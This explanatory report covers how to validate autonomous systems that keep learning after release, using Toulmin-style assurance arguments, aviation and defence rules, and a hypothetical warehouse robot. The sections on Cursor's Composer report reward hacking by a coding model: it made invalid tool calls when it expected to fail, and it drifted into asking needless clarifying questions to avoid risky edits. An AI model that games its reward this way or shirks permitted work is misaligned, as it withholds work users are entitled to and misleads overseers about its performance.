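# Validating autonomous systems that keep learning: structured arguments and the limits of fixed-software verification

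## Validation, learning in the field, and an example used throughout

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for some time without a person directing each one, such as a driverless car or a program that edits code. Before anyone relies on such a system, engineers test it and someone with authority approves it for use. The usual process assumes that the software in use is the software that was tested. But some systems now keep learning after release, so the program running in March may behave differently from the one that passed its tests in January. How far the January results apply to the March program is an open question.

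Researchers at the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a federally funded US centre managed by Stevens Institute of Technology, studied the question for the Department of Defense. They propose treating approval as the conclusion of a structured argument in which tests are one of several kinds of evidence. They take the form of the argument from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin.

### Measuring a bolt, judging a rover

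In *verification*, engineers check that a system meets its written specification. In *validation*, they judge whether it will do its intended task in the setting where people will use it.

*Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems* (Mesmer, Shapiro and colleagues, 2022) illustrates verification with a bolt. The specification gives a torque, an engineer checks the bolt with a torque wrench, and the reading shows whether it complies. The next example requires some inference. A solar panel may lose no more than 0.5% of its maximum power production in a year, and instead of waiting a year, the engineer measures production over a short period and extrapolates. This inference is well grounded and leaves hardly any room for opinion.

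A Mars rover has to reach the places scientists pick in reasonable time, run tests there and report the results to Earth, and no tool like a wrench can measure whether it will. Its positioning depends on several subsystems, so judging it takes an expert in each. It also depends on the traction of Martian soil, which people only partly understand. Engineers can bake the vehicle in a vacuum chamber to simulate the journey and drive it around a test yard, but they still have to generalise from the yard to Mars. They also have to start judging years before the rover exists, because they need to know whether a design is worth building.

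Validation also depends on the user's needs. In the SERC example, a geologist rejects the rover because it cannot position itself accurately enough for a test she needs, while an exo-biologist is satisfied with the same positioning. The rover may meet its entire specification and still be invalid for the geologist.

A better specification, one that includes the geologist's accuracy, can turn the validation problem into a verification problem. Good engineers do this, but it works only when someone can list in advance the conditions that matter. That is normally impossible for a machine that moves among people or across ground that no one has driven on.

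### What training changes

*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) describes machine learning as fitting a model to data, so that the resulting program does its task without anyone having written out the exact steps. This fitting is called *training*, and the numbers it adjusts inside the model are called *parameters*. The *algorithm* defines how the model turns an input into an output and how training adjusts the parameters.

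Suppose a moving machine follows the rule "slow down when a person is closer than *d* metres". Training sets *d* from data, so *d* is a parameter. If somebody rewrites the rule so that it also depends on which way the person is walking, the algorithm has changed. Real models have far more parameters, and it is harder to infer behaviour from them than from *d*, but the same distinction between parameters and algorithm applies.

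In *reinforcement learning*, designers score the system's actions with a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers call the resulting mapping from situations to actions a *policy*. Because the reward can come from real use as easily as from a simulator, reinforcement learning is a natural way for a system to keep learning after release.

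A *learning-enabled system* is one with at least one component whose behaviour came from training on data. This definition does not cover what happens after release. *Validation for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Sitterle, Collopy and Petrillo, 2019), slides for a SERC research review that November, distinguishes five degrees of change. The last column of the table below applies each to the toy rule.

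| Training before release | What changes in the field | The rule "slow down within *d* metres" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Nothing; the system runs "as is" | *d* keeps its factory value |
| Yes | Parameters, from new data | *d* moves as data come in |
| Yes | The algorithm, the parameters or both | The rule itself may gain or lose a condition |
| Optional; training happens in the field | Parameters | *d* has no settled value at release |
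| Optional; training happens in the field | The algorithm, the parameters or both | Neither the rule nor *d* is settled at release |

Systems become harder to approve from one row of this table to the next, but not by equal amounts. In the first row, there is one version of the system to test. From the second row on, there is a series of versions, and the tester has seen only the first. In the last two rows, the behaviour that matters does not yet exist on the day of approval, so the tester cannot examine any of it.

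Sitterle and her co-authors ask when a learning system has had enough training, when it is good enough to trust in the field, and whether its owners really want it to adjust itself automatically in use. Developers work to validate and clean training data before release, but the slides warn that they cannot do this well in the field. The slides also note that training in one military theatre does not often transfer to another ("Here ≠ There").

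*Field learning* here means a change that data from use cause in a system's parameters or algorithm after deployment. Most learning-enabled systems do not learn in this way. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, call the prevailing practice in reinforcement learning "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain only once its performance has slipped. Their examples include AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. Behdin and colleagues want the field to give up this practice, so their account is an advocate's description rather than a systematic survey. But people with other concerns describe large language models in much the same way. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) calls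 the current generation "largely static" and explains that updating a model on new tasks often damages its performance on old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

The boundary between the two terms is not sharp. A maker that collects a year of customer logs, retrains, and ships version 2 has also changed its system because of data from use. It differs from a maker that updates every few hours mostly in the time between updates and how much checking fits into that time.

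The case for the short interval is that a frozen policy becomes outdated, and Behdin and colleagues give four reasons why. The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommender changes what its users like. The surroundings also change by themselves, with the seasons or as hardware wears. The owners revise their goals. Finally, the system meets situations that no finite training phase contained. They argue that a system that still receives a reward signal in use should keep learning from it. They grant that some systems don't need to, such as a checkers program that has provably solved the game and so cannot improve its win rate.

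The four reasons for learning in the field concern performance. They do not address whether anyone can vouch for the version running tonight.

### Products that retrain from live use

The clearest commercial examples come from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts or ignores. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, put the load at more than 400 million requests a day and explain how the company turns the responses into training. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion has an expected reward of

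0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. So a policy that maximises this reward makes a suggestion when it has better than a one-in-four chance of acceptance, and otherwise shows nothing.

The training method requires data from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can train further. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The rapid releases are therefore due partly to the training method as well as to commercial pressure. Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

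In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say they can ship an improved version "as often as every five hours". In each cycle, they gather billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from user interactions, convert them into rewards, and adjust the model's parameters. They then run the new version against their test suites and release it if they find no significant regression. At that pace, the whole cycle, including testing, has to fit into five hours.

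The post describes a mistake in Composer's training. Composer often calls tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. The engineers at first discarded training examples with invalid calls, so the model was never penalized for them. It therefore learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at the task. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Code it had not written could not lower its score, so the model drifted towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without intervention. They credit monitoring with catching the drift, and they changed the reward.

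Both behaviours came from the loop between live use and training, and nobody put them in the model deliberately. Anyone validating a system that learns in the field has to reason about that loop. These particular failures do little harm, since they only annoy a programmer with a needless question.

Behdin and colleagues cite an example outside software for programmers. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed an algorithm that matches riders with drivers and updates itself from the outcomes. The team behind it wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and ran extensive experiments before the global rollout.

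Physical machines are further behind, though the gap is closing. In November 2025, *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (The Robot Report, 2025) described a pilot in which the robot maker AgiBot used reinforcement learning on an active Longcheer Technology production line. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), most of them at AgiBot, then ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks such as restocking groceries and brewing tea. The system trained one shared policy on the robots' attempts and occasional human corrections, and periodically sent the updated policy to the whole fleet. Average success reached 95%. In October 2026, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extended the idea to 96 robots. Their pooled experience raised success on a phone-packaging task from 79.2% to 98.3%. Across five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2%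 of trials, with 120 trials per task on robots that had supplied no training data.

These are good results for packing phones, though a rate of 99.2% over 120 trials means one failure. They come from research trials and a pilot rather than products on general sale, and success at a task doesn't show that a system will never hurt a bystander.

### The warehouse robot

The example is a hypothetical robot that carries pallets through a warehouse where people walk and work. It makes 200 deliveries a day, and each night it retrains the component that chooses its speed and route on that day's data. Everything else stays as it was when the warehouse received the robot: the motors and brakes, the sensors, the software that detects people, and the training procedure. This is nearly the mildest case of field learning, and it belongs in the second row of the SERC scheme because the robot's parameters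 change in the field but its algorithm does not.

The claim to validate is that *the robot completes its deliveries without striking anyone*.

Verification can settle only parts of this claim. For example, an engineer can load a pallet of known weight, run the robot at a known speed and measure the stopping distance. But the full claim also covers how the robot will behave around people who step out from behind shelving, in a building whose layout and staffing will change. The robot itself will cause some of that change. If it starts using one aisle more often, people will start to avoid that aisle, and the next week's data will come from a different pattern of foot traffic.

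The claim also has two parts that conflict. A robot that never moved would strike no one but would make no deliveries, while one that took every corner at full speed would complete more deliveries until it hit somebody. The dispatcher and the people on the floor may well disagree about the right balance, as the geologist and the exo-biologist did about the rover, and the nightly retraining will settle on some balance even if nobody has decided what it should be. Composer's history suggests how this could go wrong. If the engineers discard aborted deliveries from the training data as invalid, the robot receives no penalty for aborting and may come to abort the difficult runs. If they reward short delivery times and penalise only emergency stops, the robot receives no penalty for passing people closely unless it triggers a stop.

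If the robot works every day, it makes 73,000 deliveries in a year. Those deliveries are spread across 365 versions of the speed-and-route component, and no single version makes more than 200.

An *assurance case* would have to support the claim across all those versions. It is a documented argument, with its evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. When that property is safety, as it is here, engineers call it a safety case.

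Ellis and colleagues point out that many kinds of measurements can serve as evidence in a structured argument. For the warehouse robot, these would include stopping distances, simulated runs and delivery logs. Nightly retraining does not change the brakes, so last month's stopping distances still apply as long as the robot keeps to the speeds and loads used in the test. However, last month's delivery logs record the choices of a component that about thirty nights of retraining have since altered.

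## Why verification and validation assume fixed software

When an engineer measures the warehouse robot's stopping distance and the warehouse relies on the figure, both assume that the brakes in use are the brakes on the test floor. Engineers reason about software in the same way. Written out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. The tests show correctly how the tested version behaves.
2. The version in use is the tested version.
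3. The conditions of use resemble the conditions of the tests.
4. Whenever the system changes, somebody identifies the change and tests again.

If all four premises are true, the test results hold in the field. When a system learns in the field, its tested version is replaced after the first night, and retesting after every change becomes hard to sustain. The premises about test quality and the similarity between test and field conditions were already doubtful for ordinary software, and more so for learned models, even frozen ones.

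### Machines that stay the same

A machine is *behaviour-preserving* if the same inputs produce the same outputs throughout its working life. A lift that goes to the third floor when someone presses 3 will still do so next year, unless a part wears out or a technician alters the controller. Conventional test methods suit such machines because changes to them come from outside, through a redesign, repair or upgrade, so somebody knows about each change and can plan a test for it.

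The same property lets engineers infer how a product will behave by testing a stand-in, which they often do with a mathematical model, a prototype or a simulator. The inference works only if the stand-in matches the product in the respects that matter. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves structure in this way a *homomorphism*. An engineer who changes the product knows what she changed and can change the stand-in to match.

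Suppose the robot's maker has a simulated warehouse that contains a copy of the speed-and-route component. The maker can easily load last night's parameters into the copy. But the simulator also contains simulated people, whose habits the maker modeled on staff who shared the aisles with an earlier version of the robot. To update them, the maker needs new observations and must then check that the new simulated people are realistic. That check is itself a validation problem, and its errors add to those of the original one.

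The warehouse can easily keep track of changes to the robot, because the robot retrains at a set hour and each night's parameters can be numbered and stored. The difficulty is testing the retrained robot before morning. Cursor runs its test suites on each new version of Composer within a cycle of about five hours, but those suites cover things that a computer can check quickly. They would be of little use for finding a collision that happens once in several thousand deliveries.

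Repeating the same tests also makes them less informative. If the maker releases only versions that pass a fixed suite, then over many nights it selects for versions that do well on that suite. Each reuse of the suite makes it more likely that a version will pass but do poorly in other situations.

A system that updates itself after every action poses a further problem, because it also learns from the test and so changes while engineers are testing it. They can switch learning off for the test, but then they have not tested the system with learning switched on. The robot avoids this problem because it learns only at night.

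The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why learned models are hard to test even when the models don't change. An aircraft's performance mostly varies smoothly with speed and altitude, and testers know from physics where to expect exceptions, such as near the speed of sound, so they can measure at a few points and interpolate between them. With many learned models, a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the output, and no theory predicts where. Standard statistical test plans interpolate anyway, so they tend to make such a model look more predictable than it is, and they miss its worst behaviour.

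Even with its parameters frozen, a robot that slows down for a person at two metres and at four may still fail to slow down at three. But freezing the parameters does ensure that the fault, once found, will still be there when someone investigates.

### Fifteen days without a change

How much testing one version needs is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the robot has an unknown chance *p* of striking someone on each delivery, and that deliveries are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of *n* deliveries in a row without a strike is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given *p* with 95% confidence, the tester needs a clean run so long that a robot with that failure rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

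(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. To show that the robot strikes someone on fewer than 1 in 1,000 deliveries, the warehouse needs about 3,000 deliveries in which it strikes no one. At 200 deliveries a day, that takes 15 days, during which the robot must not change.

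The delivery robot's software changes every night, so a single version can complete at most 200 deliveries. Even if all 200 are clean, they support only the claim that the version's failure rate is below about 1.5%. A robot that struck someone on 1.5% of its deliveries would cause nearly 1,100 collisions a year.

The target of 1 in 1,000 is far too lenient, since it allows 73 collisions a year. To show that the robot will average fewer than one a year, *p* must be below 1 in 73,000, and the warehouse needs 219,000 deliveries without a collision, which takes three years on a single version. If one collision happens, the requirement rises from about 3/*p* deliveries to about 4.7/*p*, or nearly five years. So no warehouse could establish an acceptable collision rate for one robot by counting deliveries, even if the robot never learned anything after release, and learning in the field makes the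 problem harder.

Adding up the clean days of successive versions supports a claim about their average failure rate. But an average of 0.1% across fifteen versions could come from fourteen harmless ones and one that strikes someone on 1.5% of its deliveries. The total supports no claim about tonight's version without an argument that it resembles the others.

Even for a robot whose software is fixed, 3/*p* underestimates the number of trials needed. Deliveries in the same fortnight share the same staff, layout and season, so 3,000 of them provide less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. The Department of Defense also cautions its testers against using hardware failure-rate models, because software does not wear out and the errors of learned models are unpredictable in timing and size.

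Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND made this calculation famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did better, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is again 3/*p*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

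That number was daunting in 2016, when the industry was small, but a large commercial operator can now reach it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. However, the company drove those miles on a succession of software releases, so the total, like the robot's fifteen pooled days, does not describe any single version, and greater scale has not made that problem easier.

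### What the rules tie to a version

Regulators have long known that testing cannot make software safe, and their rules emphasize knowing exactly which software they are approving. Test results and approvals refer to an identified, controlled version of the software, which engineers call the *baseline*.

In civil aviation, the central document is DO-178C, a standard for airborne software from the industry body RTCA. According to Holloway (2015), in *Explicate ’78*, compliance with DO-178C's predecessor was the main route to approval for commercial aircraft software for about two decades. RTCA's committee finished DO-178C in 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013. The standard sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a malfunction could have, from Level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, which carries no objectives.

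*Explicate '78*, the final report of the same NASA project (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), gives reasons for the standard's version-control requirements, which apply at every level from D to A. Unless each item has an unambiguous label, nobody can be sure which software a test result describes. Without baselines, nobody can trace code back to the requirement it implements. Change control lets developers fix a defect without repeating every stage of the work. Archives let investigators retrieve any past version. Developers must also control their tools, because a different version of a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) may produce slightly different software from the same source.

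*Load control* is the requirement that bears most directly on learning. It ensures that only authorised software versions run on aircraft, and that someone knows which version each aircraft has. It covers both the executable code and "parameter data items", which are files of values that the code uses. Another objective requires the developer to show that each such file is correct and complete.

None of these requirements, as Holloway and Graydon describe them, mentions learning, but their effect on it is fairly clear. A parameter file might hold a value such as the distance *d* in the rule "slow down within *d* metres". If an aircraft component rewrote its own parameter file overnight, it would fly the next morning with an unauthorised version unless somebody had checked and released the new file. The standard allows the software to change, provided that people approve the change before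 the next flight.

American defence guidance is more explicit. The Department of Defense tells its testers that systems with machine learning may continue to learn and change in operation, and that tests must allow for performance that varies over time. When learning is ongoing, *regression testing*, in which engineers repeat tests after a change to check whether anything got worse, has to cover the worst case as well as the average. This requirement is sound but demanding, because ordinary statistical test plans can measure average performance, while finding the worst case requires a deliberate search for failures, in which the result of each test guides the choice of the next. Engineers would have to restart that search every night for the warehouse robot.

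Department policy also requires verification, validation and formal acceptance of the data used to develop a model, as well as of the model itself. Testers should ask whether the data are correct, whether anyone has tampered with them, and whether they fully cover the intended mission. The robot's data are whatever happened in the warehouse that day. Data from two hundred deliveries on a quiet Tuesday may be accurate but include no one running, no spilled liquid and no blocked aisle.

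The guidebook describes two further reviews that the Department's Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons. Before formal development begins, a panel must verify, among other things, that there are plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible interference by an adversary. Before fielding, a second review checks that the testing is adequate and complete. It also calls for a demonstration that people can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour found in operation. This requirement assumes that the software will change after fielding, through corrections that people make. If the weapon changed its own behaviour through learning, that change would be treated as another behaviour for people to correct.

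The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, is still writing its rules. In a concept paper of March 2024, it defined *learning assurance* as the planned work of showing that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the trained component meets its requirements and copes with data it has not seen. This definition best fits a learning process that has ended, but it does not require the process to end. EASA is cautious even about models trained in the ordinary way. It will at first keep models trained on labelled data out of aircraft components at the two highest levels of criticality, A and B, and will accept models trained on unlabelled data only at level D. It cites limited operational experience and the lack of accepted methods for meeting some of its harder objectives.

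EASA expected to take some of those methods from industry standards, including ED-324/ARP6983 on machine learning in aviation. A joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE was still working on that standard when the 2024 concept paper came out.

In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as its response to the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. EASA plans a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

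In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a further draft of the concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. A developer can train a policy by reinforcement in a simulator, freeze it, and submit it for approval like any other program, so adding reinforcement learning does not imply permission to learn in flight.

EASA's latest statement of its approach, a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, neither forbids a system to learn in operation nor describes how to approve one that does (EASA, 2026). It counts configuration control and performance monitoring as parts of assurance, warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, and advises authorities to ask applicants how they will detect and manage declining performance after deployment. The American defence guidebook also acknowledges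 learning in operation but does not specify how much testing would be enough. Medical-device regulators have gone further and approve some changes in advance.

### The case for freezing

It might therefore be sensible not to let the robot learn in the field at all. There is a strong case for freezing its software, as one accident illustrates.

Suppose the robot hits a worker at the end of an aisle in August. If the maker froze the software in June, investigators can load the same version, replay the sensor records and try to reproduce the collision. If they find a fault, they know that every robot with that version has it, and the maker can correct them all at once. If the robot has been learning since June, investigators can still test a copy of its parameters from the night before the collision, if the warehouse kept one. But to explain why that version cut the corner, they may have to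 go back through weeks of training data. Another robot of the same model that learned in a different building may or may not have the fault. If the maker corrects the fault, further learning may bring it back.

Responsibility is also easier to assign when the software is fixed, because the maker chose the behaviour and the warehouse chose how to use it. After two months of learning, the behaviour depends on both the maker's training procedure and the warehouse's traffic. The maker can blame the data, and the warehouse can reply that it was only doing its normal work. A contract could settle in advance which of them pays for a collision, but not which of them could have prevented it.

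Freezing the software removes one source of variation between test runs and lets engineers replay recorded inputs exactly, but it does not make trials in a real building repeatable. A person walking down an aisle, for example, never takes quite the same path twice. The Department of Defense observes that when a model is highly sensitive to tiny differences in its input, testers may be unable to recreate test conditions closely enough to get the same result.

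The best argument for freezing is that the owner does not have to give up learning. The maker can collect data for three months, retrain in its own laboratory, test the result for as long as necessary, and release it as a new version. Each version then makes 18,000 deliveries instead of 200. The gain is larger for a fleet, because ten robots with the same frozen version make 2,000 deliveries a day between them and could complete the 3,000 clean deliveries in a day and a half. If each robot learned separately from its own aisles, the warehouse would have ten versions every day, each making only 200 deliveries. The fleet could also share one set of learned parameters, as AgiBot's robots do, but with nightly updates each version would still make only 2,000 deliveries.

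Releasing in versions delays updates. As Behdin and colleagues point out, a frozen policy becomes outdated, and that can reduce safety as well as performance. If the warehouse moves its shelving a week after a release, a robot trained on the old layout may approach new blind corners too fast for the rest of the quarter. How much this matters depends on how quickly the surroundings change compared with how often the maker can release. With a release every month or two, a warehouse that rearranges its shelves twice a year would probably get most of the benefit of learning, and it could restrict the robot's speed by hand between a rearrangement and the next release. Nightly learning is easier to justify where conditions change within days, or where sites differ so much that no shared version suits them all.

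For the warehouse robot as described, freezing the software looks like the better default, and anyone who wants nightly learning should have to show how much adapting faster would help. But freezing establishes only the premises about versions and changes. It does not show that the tests were the right ones, or that passing them is a good reason to believe the robot is safe.

### The unstated argument in DO-178C

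Aviation is the place to look for the reason verification and validation assume fixed software, because no other field has a longer record of approving frozen programs against a detailed standard. That standard, DO-178C, consists largely of objectives a developer must meet and records it must keep. It contains few explanations of why meeting the objectives makes the software safe. In 2012, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA agreed on a project to write out the missing argument, and Holloway and Graydon did the work.

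They used the standard's own words wherever they could, speculated as little as possible about the reasons behind it, and finished drawing out the argument before they judged it. They wrote the result as an assurance case, in which each conclusion rests on premises and a *warrant*, the stated reason the premises support it.

For Level D, the least critical software to which any objectives apply, the main conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. This rests on the premises that the software's detailed requirements satisfactorily refine what the whole aircraft system requires of it, and that the finished code satisfies those detailed requirements. A supporting argument gives grounds for confidence in the evidence, and it covers version control, planning and quality assurance. The baseline is therefore a premise in an argument, and Holloway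 and Graydon could say what would go wrong without it.

Both premises concern *correctness*, meaning that the code does what the requirements ask, while the conclusion concerns *safety*. Correct software can still be dangerous if a requirement is dangerous. The conclusion therefore follows only if a separate team has analysed the aircraft's hazards, put everything needed for safety into the requirements, and assigned the software to the right level. Holloway and Graydon found that this dependence is so hard to see in the text of the standard that some of its critics seem unaware of it. They also doubt that safety and correctness can be kept separate as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions.

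The warehouse robot has the same gap. An engineer could prove that the code trains the robot each night exactly as specified, but if the specified reward penalises only emergency stops, the robot could still learn to pass people too closely.

Elsewhere in the standard, Holloway and Graydon often found no explanation they could record. For instance, to establish that Level D requirements are satisfactory, a developer must show that they comply with the system's requirements, that they are accurate and consistent, and that each can be traced to its origin. Neither the standard nor its companion document explains why these checks are enough. Level C adds others, including a check that the requirements are verifiable, but neither document explains why Level D doesn't need them. Because Holloway and Graydon had ruled out guesswork, they could only write as their warrant that meeting the objectives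 is sufficient.

Holloway and Graydon concluded that the main arguments seem generally adequate in the abstract, but that nobody can judge the supporting arguments without the details of an actual project. They therefore see some wisdom in the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product. An assessor who looks at a real aircraft can supply some of the reasoning the standard leaves out, but assessors may differ in what they supply. Holloway and Graydon suspect these differences help explain why applicants report such varied treatment.

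They could have filled the gaps with plausible reasons of their own, but they expected every reader to find something to dispute. The committee behind DO-178C had already tried to write a full rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but they had very little consensus on the reasons.

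## Toulmin's argument method applied to validation

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that formal logic poorly describes how lawyers and scientists justify their conclusions, and he proposed a six-part layout for arguments.

### Harry and the robot

Toulmin's best-known example is about a man named Harry. A speaker makes the *claim* that Harry is a British subject. When a listener asks for her evidence, she gives the *grounds* (Toulmin's word in 1958 was "data"), which are that Harry was born in Bermuda. The listener may accept this fact and still ask what it has to do with Harry's nationality. She answers with the *warrant*, that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. If the listener doubts the warrant, she can cite the nationality statutes as its *backing*. Because the law has exceptions, she adds a *qualifier* to her claim,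 the word "presumably". The exceptions are the *rebuttal*: Harry is not British if both his parents were aliens, or if he has since become an American.

The grounds are a fact about Harry, while the warrant is a rule that applies to anyone born in Bermuda. In these terms, Holloway and Graydon found that the standard they examined calls for many grounds but states few warrants.

The table gives the six parts for two versions of the warehouse robot, one that the maker has frozen and one that retrains every night. Each has made 200 deliveries a day for 90 days.

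| Part | Harry | The frozen robot | The robot that retrains nightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | He is a British subject | It will complete its deliveries without striking anyone | Its future versions will complete their deliveries without striking anyone |
| Grounds | He was born in Bermuda | This version has made 18,000 deliveries here and struck no one | Ninety versions have made 18,000 deliveries between them and struck no one |
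| Warrant | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | A machine that stays the same goes on behaving as it did in the same conditions | This training procedure, with data from this building, goes on producing safe versions |
| Backing | The nationality statutes | Mechanics, and long experience of brakes and motors | Records of the procedure at other sites; analysis of its reward |
| Qualifier | Presumably | On all but 1 in 6,000 deliveries, with 95% confidence | The same figure, but only as an average over past versions |
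| Rebuttal | Unless both parents were aliens, or he has become an American | Unless the brakes wear or the layout changes | The same, and unless some night's data teach it to pass people more closely |

Even the frozen robot gets a weak qualifier. A rate of 1 in 6,000 would allow three collisions in the next three months.

The claim and the grounds for the frozen robot are about the same software. For the robot that retrains, the grounds describe ninety versions that have already run, but the claim is about versions that do not exist yet. Facts about how past versions behaved are not enough to support that claim, so the argument also needs at least one warrant about what the training procedure does with a day of data.

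The training procedure stays fixed, so a tester can treat it as the thing under test, with a day's data as its input and a new version as its output. But each trial takes a night. Even if the tester could tell for certain whether a version was safe, ninety safe versions in a row would show only, by the same 3/*p* rule as before, that the procedure produces an unsafe version on fewer than about 1 night in 30. That allows about twelve unsafe versions a year. In practice the evidence is weaker, because no tester could be certain after 200 deliveries, and because each night's training starts from the previous night's parameters, so the nights are not independent trials. The maker could run thousands of simulated nights instead, if it trusted its simulation of people.

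The backing is the weakest entry in the last column. Toulmin held that different fields accept different kinds of backing, such as statutes in law and observations in science. Engineers can back a rule about brakes with mechanics and a long history of use, but for the rule that nightly retraining keeps a robot careful they have only a short history, which includes Composer's drift towards needless questions.

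Rebuttals are also harder to write for a learning system. The law lists the ways someone born in Bermuda can fail to be British, but a rebuttal such as "unless the robot has learned something dangerous" only repeats the original doubt. A useful rebuttal names a mechanism that someone can check, such as engineers discarding aborted deliveries from the training data.

### The Huntsville projects

The idea of basing validation on Toulmin's method came from work on spaceflight. *Warranting System Validity Through a Holistic Validation Framework* (Stevens, 2017) is a research plan by a doctoral candidate at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. Stevens wanted to know whether validation has its own logic that could tell engineers how much validation to do, so that they don't have to learn this from a launch failure. She argued that evidence needs a structure of inference around it, and she used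 Toulmin's. Her chart of the Space Shuttle's history includes the label "Accept risk solely because prior success". In Toulmin's terms, the prior success is good grounds, but the warrant, which links it to the decision to accept risk, is bad. Her planned case studies were NASA decisions, including the Challenger launch and the return to flight after the loss of Columbia.

The first SERC project brought learning systems into this work. In their 2019 slides, Sitterle and colleagues asked how to test a fully autonomous system, then offered Toulmin's model. The same three researchers, Collopy, Sitterle and Petrillo (2020), then described the project in a magazine for systems engineers, in *Validation Testing of Autonomous Learning Systems*. They use the method to structure both the test plans and the tests for systems that learn in the field, which they consider particularly difficult because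 the designer does not know which functions will need proving. The warehouse robot is an easier case, since it learns only speeds and routes and everyone knows what it must not do. If it could learn new skills, such as opening doors, its owners would first have to work out what claims to make about it.

Bryan Mesmer's team at Huntsville, which included Stevens, continued the work and delivered its final report in April 2022. They think engineers should start the argument at the first concept, when the question is why anyone believes the design is a good idea, and extend it throughout development as they add evidence and deal with rebuttals. They observe that systems engineers had mostly left such arguments to safety and security specialists, who used them more in design than in validation.

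Their diagrams are a variant of Toulmin's. Rounded boxes contain *predicates*, which are statements about the world. Some predicates are inputs, such as an observation ("Joe is an expert") or a design choice (aluminium alloy for the wheels), and others are conclusions. Hexagons contain warrants. Links run from the premises to a warrant and from the warrant to its conclusion, and their colour shows whether they confirm (blue) or disconfirm (red). Grounds and claims share one kind of box because the conclusion of one step becomes the grounds of the next. A diagram can also include a test that the engineers have not yet run and the result they expect, so it can serve as a test plan.

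A link can also run from one warrant to another. An engineer can use a red link of this kind to attack a piece of reasoning while accepting its premises and taking no position on its conclusion. Rebuttals appear as red links, and backing can appear as a blue link into a warrant. The qualifier becomes a probability. The team chose Toulmin's form partly because it can show conflicting evidence, an ability they found lacking in the notation most engineers use for such arguments.

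### Four families of warrant

People accept many kinds of reasons for a claim. Mesmer and colleagues mention trial by combat, in which a medieval litigant was judged right if his champion won. They also describe "proof by pumpkin", in which one of them, Daniel Shapiro, argued that a machine-learning algorithm was good at controlling a garden watering system because the garden produced a 600-pound pumpkin.

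They conjecture that a handful of warrant types is enough for engineering. They started from a catalogue of 96 argument schemes by the philosopher Douglas Walton and his co-authors, and sorted the ones they needed into four families. *Agreement* covers claims that people accept because somebody vouches for them or decides them. *Inspection* covers what engineers learn by examining the actual product, and *analysis* covers what they work out. *Construction* covers claims that somebody makes true by doing something.

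Each type has *critical questions*, which are standard challenges to a warrant of that type. The table lists them with an example from the warehouse for each.

| Family | Warrant | Critical question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Expert opinion | Is the expert relevant to the claim? | A safety officer judges a blind corner acceptable |
| Agreement | Common knowledge | Does the rule apply here? | People step aside for a moving pallet |
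| Agreement | Assumption | Is it reasonable, material and convenient? | No children enter the building |
| Agreement | Declaration | Does this person have the authority? | The site manager sets a speed limit |
| Inspection | Demonstration | Does it represent the real use? | The robot works a shift while the buyer watches |
| Inspection | Test | Does it address the claim? Are there defeating cases? | An engineer measures stopping distance under load |
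| Analysis | Analogy | Are the environments, tasks and systems close enough? | The robot did well in another warehouse |
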